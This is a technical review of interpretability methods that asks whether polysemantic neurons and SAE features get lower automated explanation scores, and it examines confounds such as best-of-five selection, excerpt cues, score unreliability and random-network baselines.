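*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compares PRISM's five descriptions per neuron with the single descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI. On GPT-2 XL's neurons, the single descriptions have an average AUC of 0.64. PRISM's average is 0.85 when only the best of each neuron's five descriptions is counted, and 0.65 when all five are averaged.

Comparing 0.85 with 0.64 favors PRISM, which was scored on the best of five descriptions of each neuron, while GPT-4 had only one. If five useless descriptions scored 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their average would be 0.5, as expected from guessing, but the best would score 0.7. PRISM's test with descriptions borrowed from other neurons shows the same effect. Those descriptions average 0.52, but the best of each five averages 0.65, about the same as GPT-4's 0.64 with one description of the right neuron. A fair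 test would also let GPT-4 write five descriptions and score the best.

Comparing the averages, 0.65 and 0.64, is fairer and shows no real difference. For the other three sets of units, the competing method is Output-Centric, which also produces one description per unit. It scores 0.55 on Llama's neurons, 0.57 on GPT-2 Small's SAE features and 0.58 on Gemma Scope's, each higher than PRISM's average for the same units.

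PRISM's extra descriptions may still be useful. Without the best description of each GPT-2 XL neuron, the other four have an average AUC of 0.60, while the same average for the borrowed descriptions is 0.49, so the extra descriptions seem to contain some real information. If they cover different meanings, someone who reads all five will know more about the neuron than someone who reads GPT-4's single description. The AUC can't measure this, because it scores each description separately. A better test would be to give a simulator all five descriptions at once and have it predict the neuron's activations on ordinary text.

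The methods also differ in more than the number of descriptions. PRISM uses Gemini instead of GPT-4, and longer excerpts. It picks excerpts by their average activation, which is what the AUC compares, while OpenAI picked excerpts that contain the highest single activations. A neuron that activates strongly on one word per page could get an accurate description from GPT-4 and still have a low AUC. Running PRISM with one cluster instead of five would remove most of these differences.

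### Weighted sums of concepts

An older method for vision networks does test all of a neuron's meanings together. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, predict a neuron's activation by adding up the concepts in an image:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that a concept is in the image, and each w is a weight that reflects how strongly that concept activates the neuron. For neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50, the explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image certainly contains a ski and no other concept in the explanation, the predicted activation is 2.60.

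Neuron 136 activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and less strongly for dog-like animals. Methods that use only the most highly activating images describe the snow and miss the dogs. By contrast, neuron 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different levels, so Oikarinen and Weng call it mostly monosemantic.

An explanation of only a neuron's strongest activations leaves out most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. Of 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5 percent of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent.

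To write an explanation, the method fits the neuron's activations to thousands of candidate concepts. It then builds a short list, adding a concept only if this raises the correlation by more than 0.02 on images set aside for the purpose, and stopping at ten. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates which concepts are in each image. A different SigLIP model acts as the simulator on new images. Here are the average simulation scores for neurons near the end of five networks, next to those of CLIP-Dissect, the best of the one-concept methods that the paper tests:

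| Network | Concepts per explanation | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.68 | 0.377 | 0.187 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.25 | 0.437 | 0.221 |
| VGG-16 | 6.08 | 0.497 | 0.230 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.82 | 0.349 | 0.172 |
| ViT-L/32 | 1.51 | 0.218 | 0.055 |

Having several concepts can't be the whole reason the score doubles for ResNet-50, because it also doubles for ViT-B/16, whose explanations average fewer than two concepts, and quadruples for ViT-L/32, whose explanations are even shorter. It also helps that the method uses the neuron's whole range of activations, where CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 images, and that it chooses concepts by how well they predict the activations. The similarity between the two SigLIP models helps too. With an ordinary CLIP model as the simulator, the scores for ResNet-50 are 0.296 and 0.173, a smaller but still large gap.

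Oikarinen and Weng don't report results for a one-concept version of the same method, which would show how much the extra concepts contribute. The closest comparison is between fixed-length explanations for ResNet-50, where going from four concepts to five raises the score from 0.355 to 0.377. This doesn't quite show the effect of adding a meaning, because these concepts are narrower than what most people would call meanings. For example, "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled" are three concepts, but a person would probably call them one theme.

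VGG-16 has the longest explanations and the highest scores. Oikarinen and Weng take the long explanations as a sign that its neurons are polysemantic. If they are right, polysemantic neurons can be among the easiest to predict once the explanation lists their meanings. However, VGG-16 was also the only one of the five models trained on CIFAR-100, so the training data may account for some of the difference. A short explanation doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning, because the explanation also stays short when no concept predicts the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that this is why the ViT models have short explanations, as their neurons tend to be either very easy or very hard to interpret.

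The scores are still modest. At a correlation of 0.377, the predictions account for about 14 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations. On ablation scoring, where 1 means the network behaves as it does with the real activations, Linear Explanations average 0.07 for ResNet-50 and CLIP-Dissect averages 0.02.

### Better wording for the same meanings

*NeuronScope* also writes several explanations per neuron, and refines each one up to five times. In each round, GPT-4o reads the earlier versions with their simulation scores, proposes eight new ones and keeps the best. This raises the average score in all twelve layers tested, by about 0.05 in Llama, between 0.06 and 0.10 in Gemma, and about 0.10 in Qwen.

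These gains don't show whether splitting the meanings helps, because each neuron's explanation is split into the same number of concepts before and after refinement. They do show that wording alone can change a score by up to 0.10, which is close to the 0.12 difference between the average scores of Llama's and Gemma's neurons before refinement. A gap of that size between two groups of neurons could therefore come from differences in the quality of their explanations.

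Some of the gain may also be luck. Five rounds of eight produce 40 candidates, and the highest score among them will be partly due to chance. If the scores of equally good explanations had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 40 would on average score about 0.06 above the mean. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the winner on one set of texts and reporting its score on another. *NeuronScope* scores candidates on texts that were not used to write the explanations, but it does not describe a separate set for scoring the winner.

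The paper's appendix compares NeuronScope with a method that writes one description per neuron, but it only prints their descriptions of five Llama neurons side by side, without scores. The examples don't clearly favour splitting. NeuronScope gives one neuron three explanations: "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and towns in general. The other method's description is a list of American towns, including Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, with a note that a university is often mentioned nearby. A reader could easily infer "college towns" from this, which seems more useful than any of the three explanations.

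Another neuron shows how refinement can make an explanation too narrow. Its single description covers words for combinations and sequences, such as "series", "combo" and "succession". One of NeuronScope's explanations limits "combo" to the pairing of "rabadon" and "void staff", two items in a video game. That presumably fits one of the texts very well, but it would poorly predict how the neuron responds to "combo" elsewhere.

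### Replacing neurons with other units

Researchers can also change the units themselves. In an early example from 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI raised simulation scores by training models with different activation functions. A sparse activation function leaves fewer neurons active on each token, so features are less likely to share a neuron. But the network has to be retrained from scratch, and its neurons don't correspond one to one with the old network's, so a higher average score can't show that any particular neuron lost a meaning. Neurons that are usually inactive may also be easier to predict for reasons other than having fewer meanings.

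SAEs leave the original network as it is and describe its activations with new units. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features got much better automated scores than neurons, even after they made the neurons sparse by keeping only the strongest activations. This makes it unlikely that the features scored well only because they are rarely active. PRISM's benchmark gives the opposite ranking, but its neurons and SAE features come from different models.

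Even in the same model, an SAE doesn't reproduce a layer's activations perfectly. If the parts it leaves out are the hardest to describe, as they may be, its features would be easier to predict partly because they capture less of the layer's activity. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting a neuron into subunits whose activations always add up to the original. Its main experiments use DINOv2, a vision model, and others use two small language models.

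A neuron adds up the activations of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. For every image region that strongly activates the neuron, DUNE calculates how much each of these connections contributed. It then clusters the regions by their contributions, on the assumption that dogs and violins reach the neuron through different connections. Each cluster becomes a subunit. If a connection matters clearly more for one cluster, that subunit gets its whole weight, and otherwise the subunits share it equally. (A few clusters can also win a connection together.)

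Take a neuron that computes 2q₁ + 3q₂ + q₃, where q₁ is 1 for dogs, q₂ is 1 for violins, q₃ is 1 for both, and all three are otherwise 0. The subunits share q₃, so the activations are:

| Image | Original neuron | Dog subunit, 2q₁ + 0.5q₃ | Violin subunit, 3q₂ + 0.5q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Violin | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a tenth of the images show dogs and another tenth show violins. If an explanation can name only one concept, the best choice for the original neuron is "violin", with a correlation of 0.78. After the split, the dog subunit has a correlation of 0.98 with "dog", and the violin subunit has a correlation of 0.99 with "violin". Splitting the neuron therefore makes single-concept explanations much more accurate. But an explanation that gave "dog" a weight of 3 and "violin" a weight of 4 would have predicted the original neuron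 perfectly, so in this example adding a second concept to the explanation improves prediction as much as splitting the neuron does.

### The one-concept test

Bağcı and colleagues use a simulation test that is based on the one in Linear Explanations but allows only one concept per unit. They choose the concept on one set of images and calculate the correlation between predicted and real activations on another. The average rises from 0.10 for the original neurons to 0.34 for DUNE's subunits. They ran the same test on eleven ways of replacing the layer's neurons, including eight SAEs and similar trained methods. For each set of units, they also calculated a version of Dreyer and colleagues' polysemanticity score, where higher means more polysemantic. These are some of the results:

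| Units | One-concept score | Polysemanticity score | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.10 | 0.23 | 100% |
| Standard SAE | 0.11 | 0.23 | 48% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.08 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.26 | 0.22 | 57% |
| TopK SAE | 0.27 | 0.17 | 89% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 0.32 | 0.15 | 90% |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 85% |
| DUNE | 0.34 | 0.15 | 100% |

Whether SAE features are easier to predict than neurons depends on the SAE. The standard SAE does no better than the original layer, and the JumpReLU SAE does slightly worse, although it reproduces the layer almost perfectly. The best SAEs come close to DUNE. DUNE and the Archetypal SAE differ by about 0.01, which is roughly how much DUNE's score varied between runs.

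Across all twelve sets of units, including the original neurons, the correlation between the polysemanticity score and the one-concept score is −0.86. This is unusually direct evidence, because both scores come from the same units and all the units describe the same layer. But several of the methods are closely related, and the correlation is between twelve averages, so it doesn't show that less polysemantic units are more predictable within any one set.

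Semi-NMF, a method that expresses activations as weighted sums of components, doesn't fit the pattern. Its units are nearly as polysemantic as the original neurons by this score but more than twice as predictable. Bağcı and colleagues also had three vision-language models compare pairs of units and pick the one whose top images had more in common. Semi-NMF won more of these comparisons than any other method, though six methods beat it on the one-concept test. A unit can evidently have very coherent top images and still be hard to predict over its whole range.

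One variation on DUNE shows the same thing on a smaller scale. When the team replaced DUNE's clustering algorithm with k-means, the subunits' top images became less coherent, but their one-concept scores rose slightly.

To test whether DUNE's gain comes simply from having about eight times as many units, Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's weights into random groups. The resulting subunits did substantially worse than DUNE's on the one-concept test, so it matters which connections are grouped together. This is the best evidence from these experiments that separating meanings, rather than just making more units, improves prediction.

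A neuron that DUNE splits into eight subunits counts eight times in the new average but only once in the old one. If neurons with many subunits are easy to predict, the average would rise even if splitting did not improve prediction. Averaging each neuron's subunits first would prevent this.

The same data also allow a more direct test. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons and left the other 95 alone because it found no way to divide them. If polysemantic neurons are harder to predict, the 95 should have had higher one-concept scores than the 673 before splitting. Some of the 95 may have no clear pattern, so it would be best to leave those out of the comparison.

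### The features that contribute most

An average over SAE features weights every feature equally, but some features contribute much more to the activations than others. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's contribution by its *dominance*, which is its share of the total feature activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In the median SAE they studied, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8 percent of the total activation.

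Zhang and Wang developed a ranking test, DAME, to see whether dominant features are also interpretable. They divide a feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation groups. A language model reads the feature's explanation and one example from each group, then ranks the three examples by activation. The score is the percentage of questions in which the whole order is right. Guessing would score 17 percent.

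The test covered more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 percent and the rest averaged 64.1 percent. The dominant features did worse in 65 percent of the SAEs. The gap was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs, 5.1 for TopK and 1.1 for standard ones. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the dominant features did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

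The usual unweighted averages make SAEs look slightly more interpretable than they are. If the dominant quarter of features supplies 80 percent of the activation, weighting features by their contribution would lower the average score from about 63.5 to 62.3 percent. The difference matters more to someone tracing a particular computation through a BatchTopK SAE, where the most dominant quarter scores 61.5 percent and the least dominant 69.9 percent.

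The ranking test alone isn't enough to establish Zhang and Wang's conclusion that the dominant features are less monosemantic. Suppose a feature has two equally common meanings, its explanation gives only one of them, and the low example is always inactive. A model that correctly ranks the examples that fit the explanation, puts the others last and guesses between ties would get the whole order right 42 percent of the time. If a feature has one meaning, a model that can tell active examples from inactive ones but not strong activations from medium ones would be right 50 percent of the time. These two cases are hard to tell apart, so the dominant features might just have activation strengths that are difficult to predict.

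Other results support the paper's interpretation. The gap remained among features that are active about equally often, and when longer explanations were requested. Another test used 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, so no language model had to judge anything. In these SAEs, too, the activity of the dominant features was less often confined to a single concept.

Zhang and Wang found that an SAE may divide one concept among several features, each active in a different context. For example, one feature in an SAE for Pythia-160M activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely activate together, but both push the model's output in nearly the same direction. Features like these could have high simulation scores because each has a narrow trigger that is easy to describe. Replacing a neuron with such features would then raise the average score even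 if the neuron had only one meaning.

### What the experiments can show about cause

Comparing a neuron's score under one description with its score under several can show why a polysemantic neuron scores low. If the score rises sharply when the explanation lists every meaning, the low score came from an incomplete explanation. If it stays low, the individual meanings must be hard to describe or simulate. The comparison can't show that polysemantic neurons are harder to predict, because adding descriptions doesn't change how many meanings a neuron has. It also works only if the explainer, examples and scoring text stay the same and the simulator uses all the descriptions together. PRISM's benchmark and NeuronScope's refinement don't meet these conditions. Linear Explanations comes closest, and its results suggest that some of the gain comes from listing more concepts and some from choosing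 them better.

Replacing neurons changes how many meanings a unit has, but it usually changes other things too. The new units may be active less often, respond to narrower concepts or leave out part of the original activations. DUNE rules out the last of these, and its random splits make it unlikely that the number of units explains the gain. Its subunits could still be easier to predict because they respond to narrower concepts. If a neuron for birds were split into one subunit for owls and another for ducks, the subunits might score higher on the one-concept test even though the original neuron was not polysemantic in the ordinary sense.

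Researchers could avoid this by combining units instead of splitting them. They could take two SAE features that have accurate explanations and unrelated meanings, scale them to vary equally, and add their activations. The sum would have two meanings, each as broad as before. If the two features have the same simulation score and are uncorrelated, an explanation of the sum that covers only one meaning should score about 29 percent lower. An explanation that covers both should score the same as the original two, as long as the simulator handles two meanings as well as one. Running the usual explainer and simulator on many such pairs would show how much accuracy they lose when a unit gains a second meaning.

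## Could the relation come from the way the scores are built?

The missing study might find that neurons that a language model rates as having fewer meanings also have higher simulation scores. The number of meanings could explain that correlation, but so could a flaw in either score or something else that affects both.

### Perfect scores for half-wrong explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations have simulation scores of at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron activates on everything its explanation covers and on nothing else. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. To find missed activations, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fits the explanation.

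On average, the neurons activated on 64 percent of the text that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the text that activated the neurons. F1, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday", and one for reflexive pronouns activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how a bad explanation can get a perfect simulation score. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The scoring text consists of five top excerpts, which contain "2000", and five random ones. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears somewhere. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about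 0.5 percent. (The true risk is probably higher, because a text that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too.)

Simulation scores barely penalise broad explanations, which could help create a correlation between these scores and polysemanticity ratings. A broad explanation such as "social situations" can also look monosemantic to a rater, so a neuron with such an explanation could do better on both measures than it should.

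The missed activations bear more directly on polysemanticity. If the explanations of the best-explained neurons miss half of the activating text, many of these neurons may have further meanings. However, Huang and colleagues included any activation above zero, so a weak response to an unrelated word counted as much as the strongest response. The simulation score gives weak responses little weight, which may help explain why its correlation with F1 was only −0.1.

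### Finding the excerpt without finding the word

OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the others. Chen tried a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text. It predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none elsewhere. Across 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 didn't see the excerpts in this order, so it couldn't have used the same rule. But the result shows that knowing which excerpts are active is enough to get a fairly high score.

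A small example shows why. Take two excerpts of four tokens each:

| | Top excerpt | Random excerpt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 6, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| Simulator A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Simulator B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 |

Simulators A and B get similar scores, although their predictions capture quite different information about the neuron. Simulator A correctly predicts which excerpt is active, but not which of its tokens activate the neuron. Simulator B finds the most active token but makes the same prediction for both excerpts.

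Chen separates these two kinds of success with a formula:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' average activations and their average predictions. r_w is the correlation between the tokens' activations and predictions after subtracting each excerpt's averages. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, η is 0.5. Simulator A has an r_b and an η̂ of 1, so its whole score comes from the second term. Simulator B has an η̂ of 0 and an r_w of 0.67, so its whole score comes from the first.

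A simulator that makes a constant prediction within each excerpt can score at most η, which averaged 0.288 for the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's actual score. Jev's average score was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. Of that difference, 0.027 came from telling excerpts apart and only 0.010 from predicting tokens within them.

The same problem could inflate a correlation with polysemanticity ratings. If a neuron's top excerpts all concern football, a rater is likely to see one meaning, and a simulator given the explanation "football" can pick out the active excerpts. The neuron would seem to have one meaning and the explanation would seem accurate, even if the neuron activated on only a few words in each excerpt, for reasons unrelated to football. Using r_w as the accuracy score would remove most of this advantage.

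Fuzzing, which supplied much of the evidence on SAE features, has a similar weakness. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their explanations, stores fuzzing examples that are usually centred on the feature's strongest activation. Chen's rule, which ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule would reach 0.880.

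Language models don't seem to depend on these cues, though the evidence is thin. In the few examples where the middle-token rule would give the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen also cut new windows of ordinary text at random positions, so the strongest activation could be anywhere. Jev's average simulation score for 49 SAE features was 0.331 on these windows, and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled among the features. A simulator can therefore use the explanation to score well above the shuffled baseline. The features also ranked fairly similarly on the two kinds of text, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The cues clearly affect the scores, but Chen's test doesn't show that they change which features score best.

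### How repeatable are the scores?

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examines whether SAE features keep their scores when researchers change something that shouldn't matter much, such as which activating examples they happen to draw. It uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score exactly, and a value near 0 means that its score in one run reveals nothing about its score in the next. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

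| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation scores depend heavily on which examples are drawn and hardly at all on how the explanation is worded. The draw accounted for 59 percent of the total variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. The averages were much more stable, with the mean simulation score staying between 0.57 and 0.71 across four corpora. Comparisons between large groups of features are therefore safer than comparisons between individual features, but a correlation across features depends on the individual scores.

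Random error of this kind usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the errors in two measures are independent, the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between ratings and detection scores is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.7, and the detection scores have a reliability of 0.18, as in the table. The expected correlation would then be about 0.18.

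Errors that both measures share would produce a correlation across many features even if every feature had the same number of meanings. If the rater and the explainer read the same excerpts, a draw of ten similar excerpts will make the feature look monosemantic and easy to explain. If the scoring text comes from the same draw, the simulation score will probably be high too. A more varied draw would make the feature look more polysemantic and harder to explain, and would probably lower its simulation score.

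Simulation scores may not always be this unstable. Chen compared scores from two halves of the same data, and the results suggested that Jev could rank the 49 features quite consistently, with ceilings of 0.89 and 0.93 for the two data sets. But Chen used a different model, features and simulator, and kept each feature's explanation fixed, so any study of polysemanticity and accuracy would have to measure the reliability of its own scores.

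### Good scores in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAE features often had similar fuzzing and detection scores whether or not the model had been trained, even though a model with random weights has learned no concepts. They used SAEs for Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with versions saved before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced by random numbers. The scores were most similar in the larger models.

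As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so two occurrences of "dog" had different vectors. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that the high scores in the random networks didn't come from marking cues like the ones Chen found, since those cues should have helped in the control too.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input token. An SAE can use this to form a feature that activates on a single word, and such a feature is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In the random networks, features with a wider spread had less accurate explanations. This relation was weaker in the trained network, where some features that responded to many different tokens still had accurate explanations.

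Features with fewer triggers are easier to explain even in a network that has learned nothing. A feature with several triggers can still have one meaning, since "dog", "puppy" and "hound" could all belong to one concept. But raters will often give single-word features good monosemanticity scores, so their ratings would probably correlate with simulation accuracy in a random network too. A study of a trained network would be more convincing if it found a clearly stronger correlation there than in a randomised copy.

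One feature from an untrained Pythia model also shows how an explanation can mislead a rater. Its top examples all contain the word "trainers", used for tennis coaches, training equipment and running shoes. The explanation mentions people who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations for standards or technologies. A rater who read only that explanation would count three unrelated meanings and not know that the top examples share a single word.

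### Different meanings in different corpora

A neuron can also look more monosemantic than it is when its examples all come from one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model, using sentences from four datasets. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 activated most strongly on those about what a song means. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it activated most strongly on those that begin with a date and describe a historical event. Among sentences from novels, the top examples describe people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

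The team showed annotators ten sentences at a time, without telling them whether these were a neuron's top-activating examples or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets and 14 percent of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, so a rater who saw only one dataset could easily have called most of them monosemantic.

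Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did, in 82 percent of sets. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region of this space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to have something in common. A shared theme among a unit's top examples therefore isn't enough to show that the unit represents it.

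Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether particular words become steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron–word pairs they tested showed such a trend, but only 1.9 percent showed it in all four datasets.

These results concern one activation per sentence in BERT's last layer, and the team examined earlier layers only informally. The effect may be weaker for neurons that respond to individual tokens. Still, using a single corpus could easily affect both scores. On Quora questions alone, neuron 221 would get a high monosemanticity rating, and its explanation about the meaning of songs would probably predict its activations well. Both scores would be lower on text from all four sources. A correlation found in a single corpus might therefore hold only for the meanings that occur in that corpus.

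### One word with several senses

A neuron that detects the word "bank" can look polysemantic because it responds in text about both money and rivers, and researchers may mistake this for evidence of superposition.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compares four kinds of sentence pair, in which the target words have the same or different forms and the same or different meanings. It uses 407 words with several senses and measures how similar the neurons' activations are at the target words. In all nine models tested, the same word in two senses, such as "bank", produced more similar activations on average than two different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Word form apparently has more influence on which neurons activate than meaning does.

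SAEs don't solve this problem. For a typical word in the test, between 18 and 36 percent of the active SAE features responded about equally to both senses. For GPT-2, using an SAE with four times as many features made almost no difference.

It is harder to say how many neurons researchers have wrongly called polysemantic for this reason. Among the neurons that a standard score flagged, about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. That figure comes from a dataset containing only words with several senses, so the share in ordinary text could be much lower. One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. The paper presents an SAE feature that activates on 232 different words as encoding word form, but this feature is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, so it can hardly be detecting any particular word.

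Neurons that detect a single word are easy to simulate. They therefore weaken the expected relation if the rater counts senses and strengthen it if the rater counts words. Asking the rater separately about shared words and shared meanings would distinguish these cases.

Pooling neurons from all layers could also produce a correlation that mostly reflects the difference between early and late neurons, because simulation scores and the influence of word form both fall with depth. The influence of word form falls from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, on a scale where 1 means that word form accounts for all the overlap.

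### What can push both scores in the same direction?

The most obvious shared cause is the explanation. If a model rates a neuron by reading its explanation, and the simulator uses the same explanation, a confused explanation can lower both scores. The "trainers" explanation, for example, looks polysemantic and would also lead a simulator to predict activity on units of measurement. If the quality of the explanations accounted for 30 percent of the variation in each of the monosemanticity ratings and the simulation scores, the two would have a correlation of 0.3 even if nothing else connected them.

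The bias can also be in the opposite direction. An explanation that omits a neuron's second meaning makes the neuron look more monosemantic. It also lowers the simulation score if that meaning appears in the scoring text. Which effect is larger depends on whether the explainer more often confuses meanings or omits them.

Using the same family of language models to write explanations, simulate neurons and rate polysemanticity creates another shared cause of both scores. If GPT-4 misses a grammatical pattern, it will write a poor explanation, and a GPT-4 simulator can't recover the pattern from it. A rater from the same family may also miss the pattern in the examples. The neuron would then appear polysemantic and hard to predict even if it responds only to that pattern. Switching to another company's model would help, though models trained on similar text may miss some of the same patterns.

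A less obvious problem is that rarely active neurons could do better on both measures than frequently active neurons with the same number of meanings. If a neuron is rarely active, random excerpts are less likely to reveal that its explanation misses a second meaning, which raises its simulation score. Very active units can also seem to have no pattern, as the feature that responds to 232 words does, which would lower their monosemanticity ratings.

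### Judging units without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test removes the first of these shared causes. Its judges see only excerpts, so a poor explanation can't lower a unit's score. If units that do well on this test also have accurate explanations, the correlation can't come from both scores depending on the same explanation.

The 2026 version of the study extends the human test from 56 to 105 SAE features. The human judges averaged 64 percent, and their results had correlations of 0.77 with fuzzing and 0.48 with detection, compared with 0.78 and 0.56 for Llama 3.1 70B. Since replacing the language model with people barely changed the relation with fuzzing, shared blind spots probably account for little of it.

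The measure based on example embeddings now has an even higher correlation with fuzzing, 0.87, but this figure needs more caution. Paulo and Belrose improved the embedding model by training it on features of another network, using only features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The model may therefore have learned the kind of similarity that makes fuzzing easy. Without this training, the correlation was 0.50.

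Performance in the study also depended heavily on how strongly the examples activated the feature. People found the intruder 78 percent of the time when the activating examples came from the top tenth of the feature's range, well above their overall average. In the version where all five examples activate the feature, Llama often recognised a weak example among four strong ones, but it found a strong example among four weak ones only 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the weak examples have little in common, so one of them usually looks more out of place than the strong one. If so, ratings based on top examples will make features look more coherent than they are.

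The intruder test doesn't deal with the other problems. All the examples can still come from one corpus, and a feature that activates on a single word still has an advantage.

### A cleaner test

Researchers could avoid most of these faults with a study of a few hundred neurons. It would need these steps:

1. Choose neurons from a few layers and compare each one only with neurons from the same layer that are active about equally often.
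2. Collect three separate sets of text for each neuron, one for the explainer, one for the rater and one for the simulator. Each set should include several kinds of text, and the first two should cover the neuron's whole range of activations.
3. Have a language model from a different family than the explainer and the simulator rate the examples without seeing the explanation. It should judge shared words and shared meanings separately, and people should check some of the ratings.
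4. Run the simulator on windows of ordinary text cut at random positions, and report r_w as well as the usual simulation score.
5. Simulate every neuron again with the explanation of another neuron from the same layer and frequency group.
6. Repeat the ratings and simulations with new draws of text, and measure how reliable each score is.

Shuffling the explanations across neurons directly tests whether the relation is built into the scores. A shuffled explanation contains no information about the neuron except what that neuron shares with similar ones. If polysemanticity ratings predict the shuffled scores as well as the real ones, the correlation comes from the scoring text or the simulator's general tendencies. The part of the relation that disappears under shuffling is the useful result.

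Averaging repeated draws could make even a noisy score usable. Averaging ten draws would raise a reliability of 0.18, like that of the detection scores for Pythia-160M, to about 0.68. If the reliability were zero, as it seems to be for the simulation scores in the same experiment, averaging would not help. If both measures had reliabilities of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21, and a study of about 180 neurons would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

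Two comparisons would help interpret the result. Running the same test on SAE features from a trained network and from a randomised copy of it would show how much of the relation appears without any learning. Running it on sums of two unrelated SAE features would show whether the test can detect an effect of polysemanticity. If the sums got the same ratings and scores as the original features, finding no correlation among ordinary neurons would be very weak evidence that polysemanticity and simulation accuracy are unrelated.
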